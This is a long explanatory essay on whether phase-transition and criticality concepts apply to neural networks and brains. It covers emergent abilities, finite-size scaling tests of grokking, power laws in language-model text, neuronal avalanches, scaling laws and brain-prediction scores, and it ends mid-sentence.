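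This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which accuracy rose steeply once language models passed a certain size. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, recount that Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, and compared its appearance to a phase transition. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these steep rises came from scores that give no credit for partly correct answers. When they used continuous scores, most of the curves were smooth, though they allowed that some jumps could be real.

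*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) still describes the question as debated. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden jump in accuracy is poor evidence of a sudden jump in the underlying skill. But their argument doesn't show that every skill improves smoothly, and going from 1% to 36% accuracy is a real change for someone who needs the whole answer to be correct.

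Neither side's plots can be used to distinguish a phase transition from a crossover. That requires comparing curves from systems of several sizes, and these plots already use model size as the horizontal axis. Hong and Hong avoid the problem with scores by tracking continuous measures of vocabulary while a small model learns to imitate Shakespeare. Several of these measures change at the same point in training, but the change could equally be a crossover because they tested only one model size.

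A curve that steepens with size is not enough to establish a phase transition. If answer length counts as size in the token example, a model gets half of its answers right at a per-token accuracy of 0.871 for 5-token answers, 0.966 for 20-token answers and 0.993 for 100-token answers. The curves get steeper as answers get longer, but the midpoint keeps moving towards 1, and the curves never cross between 0 and 1.

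### Finite-size scaling, step by step

Finite-size scaling requires a size variable, a quantity that can be increased without changing the kind of system being studied. For a magnet, this is the number of spins. If enlarging the system also changes its kind, the curves from different sizes are not comparable and the test cannot be used.

The next step is to measure an order parameter m at many values of a control parameter f, such as temperature. If there is a phase transition, the change in m should become steeper and occur over a narrower range of f as the system grows. If the width of that range stays the same, there is no sign of a transition.

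The third step looks for a common crossing. Near a continuous transition, a system of size L should follow

m = L^(−β/ν) F[(f − f_c) L^(1/ν)]

where f_c is the critical value of f, β and ν are exponents, and F is the same function for every size. Physicists repeat the measurement many times and calculate the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets denote averages. The factor L^(−β/ν) appears four times in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. At f = f_c the argument of F is zero for every L, so U has the same value at every size and the curves cross. If they don't cross, or if the crossing keeps drifting as the system grows, the case for a transition fails.

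The fourth step is to measure the susceptibility, a measure of how strongly m fluctuates. At a phase transition, its peak grows without limit as the system grows. At a crossover, the peak levels off, and the change fails this step.

It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only then. At a first-order transition two phases coexist, so repeated measurements fall into two groups and U has a negative dip. Suppose a magnet is strongly ordered in one measurement out of ten and has m near zero in the other nine. Then U = 1 − 1/(3 × 0.1), or about −2.3. If the evidence at this step is mixed, the order remains undetermined, but the earlier results are still valid.

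### Applying the test to grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. The networks soon got every training example right but did very badly on the rest. Much later they quite abruptly got the rest right too. Power and colleagues called this grokking. Researchers often describe it as a phase transition based on a single steep curve.

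Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied finite-size scaling to it in March 2026. Their size variable is p, and their control parameter is the fraction f of the p² possible sums that the network trains on. To get an order parameter, they give the trained network sums it has not seen and record the activity just before its output layer. They then calculate

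m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all other directions)

If the top five directions contain 90% of the variance, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they contain 99%, m is about 4.6. Networks that generalise on this task represent numbers with a few regular waves, so their activity should be concentrated in a few directions.

Bi and colleagues trained the same small transformer design with 50 random seeds for every combination of 13 primes and 10 fractions, 6,500 runs in total. They then ran a denser follow-up near the apparent boundary, with larger primes.

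| | First sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing of the U curves | 0.390 (spread 0.057) | 0.418 (spread 0.019) |
| Drift of the crossing with p | Not significant | Not significant |
| AIC difference in favour of unlimited growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

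The Akaike information criterion (AIC) compares how well two formulas fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Here one formula is a power of p, which grows without limit, and the other is proportional to 1 − exp(−bp), which levels off. Each has two parameters, so the penalty is the same for both. An AIC difference above 10 usually counts as strong support for the formula with the lower value.

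It remains unclear whether the transition is continuous or first-order. The first sweep suggested a continuous transition. In the follow-up, U turned negative for the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order one, but the 50 runs at each setting formed a single group instead of the two expected at a first-order transition. Bi and colleagues also failed to measure the exponents reliably, with estimates of 1/ν ranging from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared.

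### How good are the choices?

The order parameter m is continuous and describes the network's internal state instead of scoring its answers, so it avoids the objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised. Using the top three directions instead of the top five made little difference, though using ten weakened the result. But m has no upper limit and need not be near zero in either phase, so its variance between runs could grow with p simply because its typical values do.

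The evidence on fluctuations is weaker than the difference of 16.8 makes it look. If each prime contributes one point to the fit, the levelling-off formula had about exp(16.8/6) ≈ 16 times the squared error of the power law, but on only six points. For the 13 primes of the first sweep, the ratio was about 2.4. The levelling-off formula also can't grow faster than in proportion to p, so it would fit worse than the power law on any data that did, even if the growth stopped at larger primes. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this simple alternative and not every possible crossover.

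Using p as the size variable has the advantage of leaving the network and the training method unchanged, unlike varying the network's width. Theboundary also doesn't drift as p grows, which supports the choice. It would move to lower fractions if networks needed a certain number of examples per answer instead of a certain fraction of all sums. But a fixed network can't handle an unlimited p, so the infinite system that the theory refers to doesn't exist here. Bi and colleagues note that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger primes.

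Training time is a more immediate problem. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples each. At f = 0.4, that is more than 13,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 325 for p = 397. A network that had not generalised by then might have done so with more training, so the boundary near 0.4 may partly reflect the limit on steps. Training the largest primes several times longer would show whether the crossing moves. Without those runs, the results are good evidence that the change sharpens around a common boundary, but not that it is a true singularity.

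Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, used the number of weights N as the size variable instead. The main task has only four examples, which serve for both training and testing, so delayed generalisation cannot occur. Wang added a training rule that passes large gradients on to linked weights, and measured the largest resulting cascade. The cascade's size grew as N^0.90 before the network learned the task and as N^1.20 afterwards. This difference between the two stages doesn't show that the change between them becomes singular as N grows.

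### Five accounts of the delay

A long delay before a network generalises does not require a phase transition. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If the decay is weak, a network first fits its data quickly and then drifts slowly towards smaller weights that fit equally well. The drift takes a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, and the network can start to generalise during it. A physical account has to predict more than this delay. One such account, *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), describes a "liquid" network that freezes into a sparse "solid", but acknowledges that none of the many ways to estimate a network's entropy is unambiguous.

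*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks trained with added noise until they reach equilibrium. Its theory covers how the final state depends on data, noise and width, but not how long training takes to reach that state. In one task, a student network learns from a teacher whose output is a linear term plus a small cubic term in a weighted sum of the inputs. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the teacher's. At first all the overlaps fluctuate around zero. Past a threshold, some units jump to an overlap near 1 or −1 while the others stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour.

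The threshold depends on a single combination of settings,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

for n examples, d inputs, N hidden units, noise variance σ² and a constant σₐ² that sets the size of the output weights. The predicted critical value is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, this corresponds to σ² ≈ 0.18, and the experiments showed the transition there. It also sharpened when Rubin and colleagues enlarged the network, the inputs and the dataset together. The main weakness is that their approximation removes the gap between training and test error, so the theory does not describe memorisation. Other solvable models point to a continuous transition. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites work by Bojan Žunkovič and Enej Ilievski that derives exact critical exponents for networks learning simple rules.

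Bi and colleagues found a single group of runs, which is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' prediction of two groups of units inside each network. The runs would look alike if each had roughly the same share of its units in each group.

**Noise-driven escape.** Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network gets stuck in a poor valley of the loss until batch noise pushes it over a barrier. The average escape time should then follow the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions,

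τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and T, the temperature they assign to batch noise, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size would square the ratio τ/τ₀, from a thousand to a million, for example.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on linear networks with two features to learn. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). Networks placed in a valley with only one feature learned stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. When the researchers varied the learning rate tenfold, the logarithm of the escape time closely followed the predicted straight line. This is good evidence of barrier crossing in these networks, but the networks that started from random weights did not grok. The fit also implies a barrier about 50 times higher than the one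 Ersoy and Wiesner calculate along the easiest route. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

**The size of the weights.** Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested a cause directly. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. In their networks it rose during memorisation and then fell under weight decay, and for a given task and strength of decay, generalisation always came at nearly the same norm. To find out whether that norm was necessary, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value. The networks generalised at every norm they tried for p = 59, but the delay grew steeply:

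| Held norm, relative to usual value | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, the time was proportional to exp(7.5ρ), and the same exponent fitted four primes. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect. At the highest norm, no run had generalised after 20,000 steps, but most had by 30,000. An earlier experiment with the 20,000-step limit had led the researchers to conclude that a high norm prevents grokking.

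This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the accounts, but the effect largely disappears in networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activity inside the network, which makes the size of most weights irrelevant. Most large language models use some form of normalisation.

**Relaxation in a glass.** Zhang, Shang and colleagues argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) that ordinary training lowers the loss too fast, like a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes a glass. The network gets stuck in a state that memorises, although states that generalise are more numerous and no barrier separates it from them. They also built an optimiser that eliminates grokking and finds solutions that generalise with a high weight norm, so a falling norm cannot be the whole explanation of grokking.

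In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for glassy motion in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They split a network into copies, added slightly different noise to each, and compared the copies' weights later. Copies that split early drifted apart, while those that split after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed nearly identical for a long time. This is a form of ageing, but Baity-Jesi and colleagues had already found ageing in a network without barriers, so ageing is not specific to grokking. The weights also kept slowing down long after the network had generalised, which makes it doubtful that slowness alone delayed generalisation.

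Chan and colleagues' intervention is more informative. Physicists speed up simulations of glasses by swapping particles, so the team swapped randomly chosen weights within each layer whenever training followed too straight a path. The network generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. These runs used no weight decay, and swapping weights leaves the weight norm unchanged. But adding random noise also shortened the delay before generalisation, so the benefit may come from disturbance in general.

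Chen and colleagues treat training time as an inverse temperature, weight decay as a magnetic field and the squared weight norm as the order parameter. Hidden units have no positions, so they calculate how strongly each pair interacts through the loss and arrange 500 units in a line with strongly coupled units close together. They then merge neighbouring pairs, as in a renormalisation-group step for a magnet, and fit a 2 × 2 matrix to the change in the couplings. They derive five critical exponents from the matrix's two eigenvalues, and these exponents agree with direct measurements to within 10%.

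All five predictions come from two numbers, so their matches are weaker evidence than five independent matches would be. Chen and colleagues fitted three of the measured exponents over different stretches of training: epochs 107 to 133, 153 to 171 and 180 to 256. They placed the critical point at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, but the fluctuations in the weight norm peak at epoch 118. The line of units is also a poor substitute for real space, because the closest pairs interact only about twice as strongly as the most distant ones.

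Their best evidence is that, across seven primes, the relative spread between runs in the time of generalisation shrank roughly as p^(−0.71), close to the predicted p^(−0.69). This result doesn't depend on the line. Larger primes supply more examples, so it isn't surprising that the spread shrinks with p, but the predicted rate is specific enough to test on other networks.

### Which experiments would separate them?

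The accounts do not all describe the same change. Rubin and colleagues vary noise or data at equilibrium, Bi and colleagues vary data and look at the end of training, and Chen and colleagues follow a network through time. More than one account could be right, but they make different predictions about what should change the delay or what should appear near the boundary.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
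|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | Two groups of units inside one network near the boundary | Found in the cubic task; not tested in the transformers of Bi and colleagues |
| Noise-driven escape | Log of the delay proportional to batch size divided by learning rate | Holds for learning rate in deliberately trapped linear networks; batch size not varied |
| Weight norm | Delay grows exponentially with the held norm | Confirmed without layer normalisation; largely fails with it |
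| Glass relaxation | Slower cooling or added disturbance shortens the delay | Swaps and noise both shorten it |
| Renormalisation flow | Fixed exponents, including the spread between runs | Agrees in one type of network |

Truong, Chan, Chen and their colleagues all trained on the full dataset at every step, so there was no batch noise, and their networks still grokked. This counts against noise-driven escape as a general explanation, because the Arrhenius law would make the delay infinite without that noise. Barrier crossing may still matter in other networks, such as those that start out trapped.

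The network that Truong and colleagues used has no layer normalisation, so researchers could hold its norm fixed and vary the batch size at a constant learning rate. The delay should grow exponentially with batch size if batch noise drives the escape, but hardly change if the norm sets the timescale. Researchers could then add weight swaps, still at a fixed norm. A much shorter delay would show that the norm is not the only control and would favour the glass account, particularly if swaps shortened the delay more than plain noise of the same size.

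To test for a first-order transition, researchers could train two sets of networks on the same fraction of sums, near the boundary that Bi and colleagues found, starting one set from random weights and the other from weights that already generalise. If the transition is first-order, the two sets should stay in different states for a long time, and individual networks should contain two distinct groups of units. The simplest check of the renormalisation account is to increase p and see whether the gap between the peak in fluctuations and the steepest rise in accuracy, which is 27 epochs at p = 97, shrinks in relative terms.

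## Do power laws show that a system is at a critical point?

The critical exponents that Chen and colleagues derived for grokking are the powers in power laws, which are relations of the form y ∝ x^(−a). Doubling x always divides y by 2^a, so a plot of log y against log x is a straight line. Critical points typically produce power laws. For example, at the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, the correlation between spins a distance r apart falls as r^(−1/4). Away from a critical point, correlations usually fall exponentially with distance.

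Many researchers have argued that a system is critical because it shows a power law, as critical systems do. This doesn't follow, because power laws have other causes. A power law could still be good evidence of criticality if those causes were rare, but they are common. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, mention an old example, text typed at random. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letters and a space bar with equal probability. Each extra letter makes a given word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of that length. A word's frequency therefore falls roughly as its rank to the power −ln 27/ln 26, or about −1.01. Real languages follow nearly the same rule, known as Zipf's law.

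### Copying on a tree

Besides Zipf's law for word frequencies, text also follows a power law involving distance. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found that the information one character gives about another in English and French text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. They found the same pattern for notes in a piece by Bach and bases in human DNA, and showed that a simple branching process can produce it.

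Start with a single symbol, +1 or −1, and replace it with two children. Each child matches its parent with probability 0.85 and differs with probability 0.15, so the correlation between parent and child is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Repeat this until there is a long row of symbols. Every link in the family tree multiplies the correlation by 0.7. Two symbols r places apart in the final row typically have a common ancestor about log₂ r generations back, so about 2 log₂ r links connect them. Their correlation is therefore

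0.7^(2 log₂ r) = r^(2 log₂ 0.7) ≈ r^(−1.03)

This is a power law, and it requires no tuning. A factor of 0.9 per link gives r^(−0.30), and a factor of 0.5 gives r^(−2). Every factor between 0 and 1 gives a power law, so observing one does not show that the factor has a special value.

If each symbol instead copied its left-hand neighbour with the same accuracy, the correlation would be 0.7^r. At a distance of four places, the tree and the chain both give 0.24. At 64 places, the tree gives 0.014 and the chain about 10⁻¹⁰. Lin and Tegmark proved that no finite-state process in which each symbol depends only on the one before can produce a power law. A power law in text is therefore good evidence against such chains, though it is poor evidence for a critical point. Lin and Tegmark say that some grammars exhibit "criticality", but they use the word to mean the power-law decay itself.

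### Does language sit at a phase transition?

Language models often repeat themselves at a low sampling temperature and produce nonsense at a high one. Natural-looking text appears in between, which suggests that language might lie at a critical point between an ordered phase and a disordered one. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) tested this idea on Pythia, a family of open models, mainly using the version with 160 million weights. They labelled each generated word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position correlates with a proper noun later in the text.

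At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero as distance increased. At 1, it fell as the distance to the power −0.2, and at 1.6 it fell faster. Nakaishi and colleagues added up the correlations within texts of different lengths. The total grew in proportion to length at temperatures below about 1 but levelled off at higher ones. They saw the same pattern in models with up to 2.8 billion weights and in models of five other languages. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared after about a hundred steps.

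This is better evidence than a power law alone, because it compares several sizes and the behaviour differs on either side of a boundary. Growth in the total would not have been enough, because the total in the tree example also grows without limit once the factor per link exceeds about 0.71, even though the correlation follows a power law on both sides of that value. However, the tree's total grows more slowly than the length of the text, whereas growth in proportion to length implies a plateau like the one in Pythia's low-temperature text.

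The further conclusion that natural languages are critical is less secure. Nakaishi and colleagues support it by showing that the fully trained model fits real text best at a temperature of about 1. Training would produce this result with or without a phase transition, because it adjusts the weights to make real text as probable as possible at a temperature of 1.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, studied how sampling temperature affects text from a completely known language. They built artificial languages on trees like the one above, but with a vocabulary of 16 symbols and random rules for which pairs of children a symbol can produce. In the main version, each tree has ten generations, which gives texts of 1,024 symbols. They calculated the exact probability of each next symbol, without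 training a network, and sampled at different temperatures.

The correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested, and the exponent changed smoothly. There was no plateau at low temperature and no clear exponential decay at high temperature, although at the highest temperatures noise left as few as three levels of the tree to fit. The result also held for grammars that forbid some combinations of symbols. Kühn and Rosenow explain it with an Ising model on a tree, in which temperature changes the factor per link and therefore only the exponent. They caution that the analogy is approximate because sampling temperature acts on one symbol at a time, while the Ising temperature acts on the whole system.

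A power law in a trained model's text therefore does not show that its temperature is critical, because hierarchical structure can produce a power law at any temperature. But the experiment does not rule out a phase transition in trained models, which learn imperfectly and from languages much richer than a fixed tree. The tree grammar did not produce a plateau, which makes Pythia's more interesting. Nakaishi and colleagues attribute the order at low temperature to repetition, which may not be able to continue indefinitely in a fixed tree.

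Power laws can appear over a range of temperatures even in a system with a real phase transition. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) concerns grammars whose rules depend on neighbouring symbols. It describes a kind of transition, known from two-dimensional magnets, in which correlations follow power laws throughout a phase. In such a system, a power law would not show how close the temperature was to the transition.

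### Peaks, crossovers and a threshold at 7 billion

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden changes in a model's output without relying on power laws. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, they compared the texts that a model produces just below and just above each temperature. For a Pythia model with 70 million weights and one prompt, the texts changed fastest at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues call both changes transitions, but say the one at 0.5 is perhaps better described as a crossover. They found a similar change in a basic model that picks each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the other words.

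Words chosen independently of each other cannot undergo a collective change. Suppose each word is a choice between two options whose scores differ by 1.2, and let the energy be minus the score. At low temperature nearly every choice is the better option, and at high temperature the choices are close to even. The average energy changes fastest at a temperature of 0.5, which is set by the gap between the scores. The curve of average energy per word is the same for ten words as for ten million, so the change doesn't get sharper as words are added.

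In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) compare language models to the O(N) model, which generalises the Ising model by making each spin an arrow with N components. They treat the list of numbers that represents each token as a spin and define the energy of a text from the products of these lists. In six Qwen2.5 models, the energy rose with sampling temperature up to about 1.2. Above that, it fell in the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. They infer that there is a second transition at about 7 billion weights, and that models beyond it have abilities that smaller ones lack.

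Sun and Haghighat tested no model between 3 and 7 billion weights, so their data could equally fit a gradual change or a threshold anywhere in that range. Attention can link any two tokens, whereas spins in the O(N) model interact only with their neighbours, and the mapping assumes, without a test, that the weaker links don't affect critical behaviour. They fit an exponent α to the energy curve and convert it into a dimension for the system with the formula d = 2(2 − α)/(1 − α), which gives dimensions from 5.9 to 7.3. But any α between 0 and 1 gives some dimension above 4, so getting a dimension from the formula doesn't test the model.

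### Avalanches in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about the same inference since 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded the activity of rat cortex on arrays of up to 60 electrodes. Activity came in bursts with silence before and after, which they called neuronal avalanches. The number of avalanches of size s fell as s^(−3/2), up to the size of the array, and activity at one site led, on average, to activity at one other. A critical branching process has both properties. If the average were below one, bursts would die out quickly, and if it were above one, they could grow without limit.

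*Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reports that a power law fits recordings from rats and monkeys better than exponential, lognormal or gamma distributions. Touboul and Destexhe questioned whether such power laws show that a system is critical. They simulated a standard network of spiking neurons, with settings well away from any transition between its modes of activity. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, close to the critical values of 1.5 and 2. Yet the network recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. The power laws remained when they replaced the neurons with independent random units.

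Defenders of brain criticality responded by asking for more than a power law. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), the neuroscientist Keith Hengen says that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise", and relies instead on a relation between exponents. If sizes fall as s^(−a), durations as T^(−b), and average size grows with duration as T^γ, then the relation is

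γ = (b − 1)/(a − 1)

Touboul and Destexhe's simulated network fails this test, since the formula gives a γ of 2.64 but the measured value was 1.50. But the relation does not depend on criticality. If an avalanche's duration fixes its size, s = T^γ, then changing variables from size to duration turns s^(−a) ds into T^(−γa + γ − 1) dT. Setting that power equal to −b gives the relation. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, also note that it holds in scale-invariant systems whether or not they are critical. Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, found two non-critical systems that passed every test in an earlier paper that claimed criticality.

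### A hidden cause

Zipf's law also appears in neural activity if each pattern of firing and silent neurons counts as a word. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) calls the law "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality". In *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2013), Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta showed that neurons can produce Zipf's law without interacting, if they all respond to something that varies, such as the brightness of a scene.

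Suppose, for example, that 100 neurons fire independently, each with probability p, and that p itself varies evenly between 0 and 1. Every number of active neurons from 0 to 100 is then equally likely, with probability 1/101. Only one pattern has no active neurons, but 100 patterns have one and 4,950 have two, so the individual patterns in these groups have probabilities of 1/101, 1/10,100 and 1/499,950 respectively. If all patterns are ranked from most to least probable, these groups, together with their mirror images in which nearly all the neurons fire, end at ranks 2, 202 and 10,102. Rank times probability is about 0.02 at all three ranks, which is the pattern described by Zipf's law.

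Schwab and colleagues also studied a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly. Its firing patterns followed Zipf's law closely, and so did those of a simulated neuron that fired randomly at a rate set by the same moving image. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* shows that hidden variables can also produce avalanches without fine-tuning.

Crosser and Brinkman (2025), in *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, object that hidden variables do not rule out criticality, since even the Ising model can be rewritten as independent spins that respond to hidden variables. They ask instead whether the long correlations arise inside a circuit or come from its input. In simulations of 15,625 neurons, correlations followed a power law if either the circuit or its input was near a critical point. But after a sudden disturbance, the circuit's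 recovery followed a slow power law only if the circuit itself was near a critical point. Experimenters could apply this test to living tissue by stimulating neurons with light.

Some experiments also intervene on the brain. Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used drugs to increase or reduce excitation in cortical samples, and the avalanche sizes departed from a power law in both cases. When experimenters closed one eye of an animal, power laws in its visual cortex broke down and returned over about a day. A brain that regulates itself towards a critical point should behave like this. Sipling and colleagues instead explain the power laws by neurons depleting resources that recover slowly. In a simulation of this mechanism, power laws persisted while the recovery timescale more than tripled, from about 25 to 82 units. To test the two explanations, they propose slowing the supply of energy to cultured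 neurons. If the neurons are near a critical point, the power law should soon give way to an exponential, but on their account it should survive over a wide range of supply rates.

Simões and Andrade (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, offer new support for criticality. They use avalanche statistics to derive that larger brains should have lower firing rates, and the predicted exponents agree with data from several mammals. This goes beyond fitting the avalanches, but the same prediction might follow for a non-critical system with the same avalanche statistics. Hengen now calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain" in WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*. Erdi and Ribeiro (November 2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, describe the hypothesis as influential but still debated. The experiments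 make some form of self-regulation plausible but have not established that the brain regulates itself towards a critical point.

### Why does loss fall as a power of model size?

Neural scaling laws are power laws that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. Sun and Haghighat write that in physics, power laws are "almost synonymous with phase transitions". They list 2020 measurements by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in which the loss of language models fell as the number of weights to the power −0.076 and as the amount of data to the power −0.095. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the loss by about 16%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many.

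Several mechanisms produce a power law without a critical point, and in each the exponent depends on a property of the data. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan derive the exponent from the data's geometry. If the data lie on a surface with d dimensions and the network divides it into about P cells, the width of each cell is proportional to P^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight line or plane within each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, and therefore to P^(−4/d).

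Alexander Maloney and colleagues instead assume that the data consist of many components of decreasing size. If component k contributes k^(−(1+a)) to the loss, and a network with P weights captures the largest P components, the remaining loss is proportional to P^(−a). Eric Michaud and colleagues get the same sum from separate skills. In their model, text requires skill k with frequency k^(−(1+a)), and larger networks learn more skills.

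| Mechanism | Property of the data | Predicted exponent | Value needed for 0.076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Number of dimensions, d | 4/d | d ≈ 53 |
| Components | How fast their sizes fall, a | a | a = 0.076 |
| Skills | How fast their frequencies fall, a | a | a = 0.076 |

The slope of a straight line on a log-log plot is a single number, and each mechanism has a free quantity that can be adjusted to match it. Testing a mechanism therefore requires measuring that quantity separately. Sun and Haghighat's estimates of the dimension of generated text, between 5.2 and 6.2, would give an exponent of about 0.7 in the geometric formula, roughly nine times too large. That may be the wrong dimension, but then researchers would need an independent reason for choosing another.

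The exponent also depends on how researchers treat the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. Suppose the loss falls from 4.00 to 3.36 when a model becomes ten times larger. Using the whole loss gives an exponent of 0.076. If no model can remove 1.70 of the loss, the removable part falls from 2.30 to 1.66, which gives an exponent of 0.14. The geometric formula would then give 28 dimensions instead of 53.

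Correlations within text offer another way to predict how loss depends on data. Kühn and Rosenow point to work by Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart that connects the two in tree-like grammars. Random error in a correlation estimated from D examples is about D^(−1/2), so if correlations fall with distance r as r^(−β), a network can detect them only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). In the tree with a factor of 0.7 per link, detecting correlations twice as far apart takes about four times as many examples. Researchers can measure both β and how much a longer context improves prediction before they plot a scaling law.

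Researchers could separate the two mechanisms more clearly by changing how often a training set requires each skill, keeping the data's dimension fixed, and training models of several sizes. The power law's slope should change if the frequency of skills determines it, but not if the dimension does.

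## What does resemblance between trained networks and brains show?

Researchers look for power laws in both trained networks and brains, and they also compare the two directly. Someone who calls a network brain-like may mean that its units resemble neurons, that its internal activity matches recordings from brains, or that the match explains why brains work as they do. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true of a network without the others being true.

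### Is an artificial neuron like a nerve cell?

Engineers often call a network's units neurons. Spivak and Hosgood (2021), in *Deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems*, argue that this comparison with nerve cells "doesn't even type check", a programmer's phrase for putting one kind of object where another belongs. They match units with synapses instead, because learning changes the synapses in a brain and the weights in a network, and they treat the weights as part of the units. They match the wires between units with nerve cells, because both carry information.

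Spivak and Hosgood's mapping shows a limitation of standard networks. When they redraw a network with its wires as boxes, the boxes that feed a unit never exchange signals with one another, whereas the components of an electronic circuit can. They describe a more general kind of system that allows such exchanges, but do not explore its applications.

The argument depends on where one puts the weights. A programmer can instead attach each weight to a connection, and the network will compute the same function. Connections then correspond to synapses and units to cell bodies, as in the usual comparison. Both mappings are therefore consistent with the mathematics, though Spivak and Hosgood are right that the shared word "neuron" isn't evidence for either. The choice between them matters little for the other two claims, which concern patterns of activity.

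### How a brain-prediction score works

To compute a brain-prediction score, an experimenter presents the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, and records the activity in both. For each recorded neuron, electrode or small volume of a brain scan, a computer then looks for a weighted mixture of the network's units that reproduces the responses. If yᵢ is the response to stimulus i and xᵢ is the list of unit activities, a common method called ridge regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

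Σ (yᵢ − b·xᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

The second term keeps the coefficients small. Without it, a network with more units than there are stimuli could usually fit the recordings perfectly, including the noise. The experimenter uses b to predict responses to stimuli left out of the fit, and the score is the correlation r between predicted and actual responses. Many studies divide r by a ceiling, such as how well recordings from one animal predict those from another. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.5 then counts as 80%.

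The method became popular after Daniel Yamins and colleagues applied it in 2014 to monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the neural recordings better, and the best explained about half of the explainable variance. Nobody had trained these networks to imitate neurons, so the result suggested that a demanding visual task pushes brains and networks towards similar representations.

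### What else can produce a high score?

A regression can predict brain activity from a network if some mixture of the network's units matches that activity, and very different networks can contain such a mixture. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with brain scans of people who saw 62 images of objects. They tested whether images that produce similar activity in a network also produce similar activity in human inferior temporal cortex (IT). After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine networks predicted these similarities well. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the brain shares a particular network's design.

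A network might also score well because its activity is varied enough to reproduce almost anything. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), measured this variety with the participation ratio,

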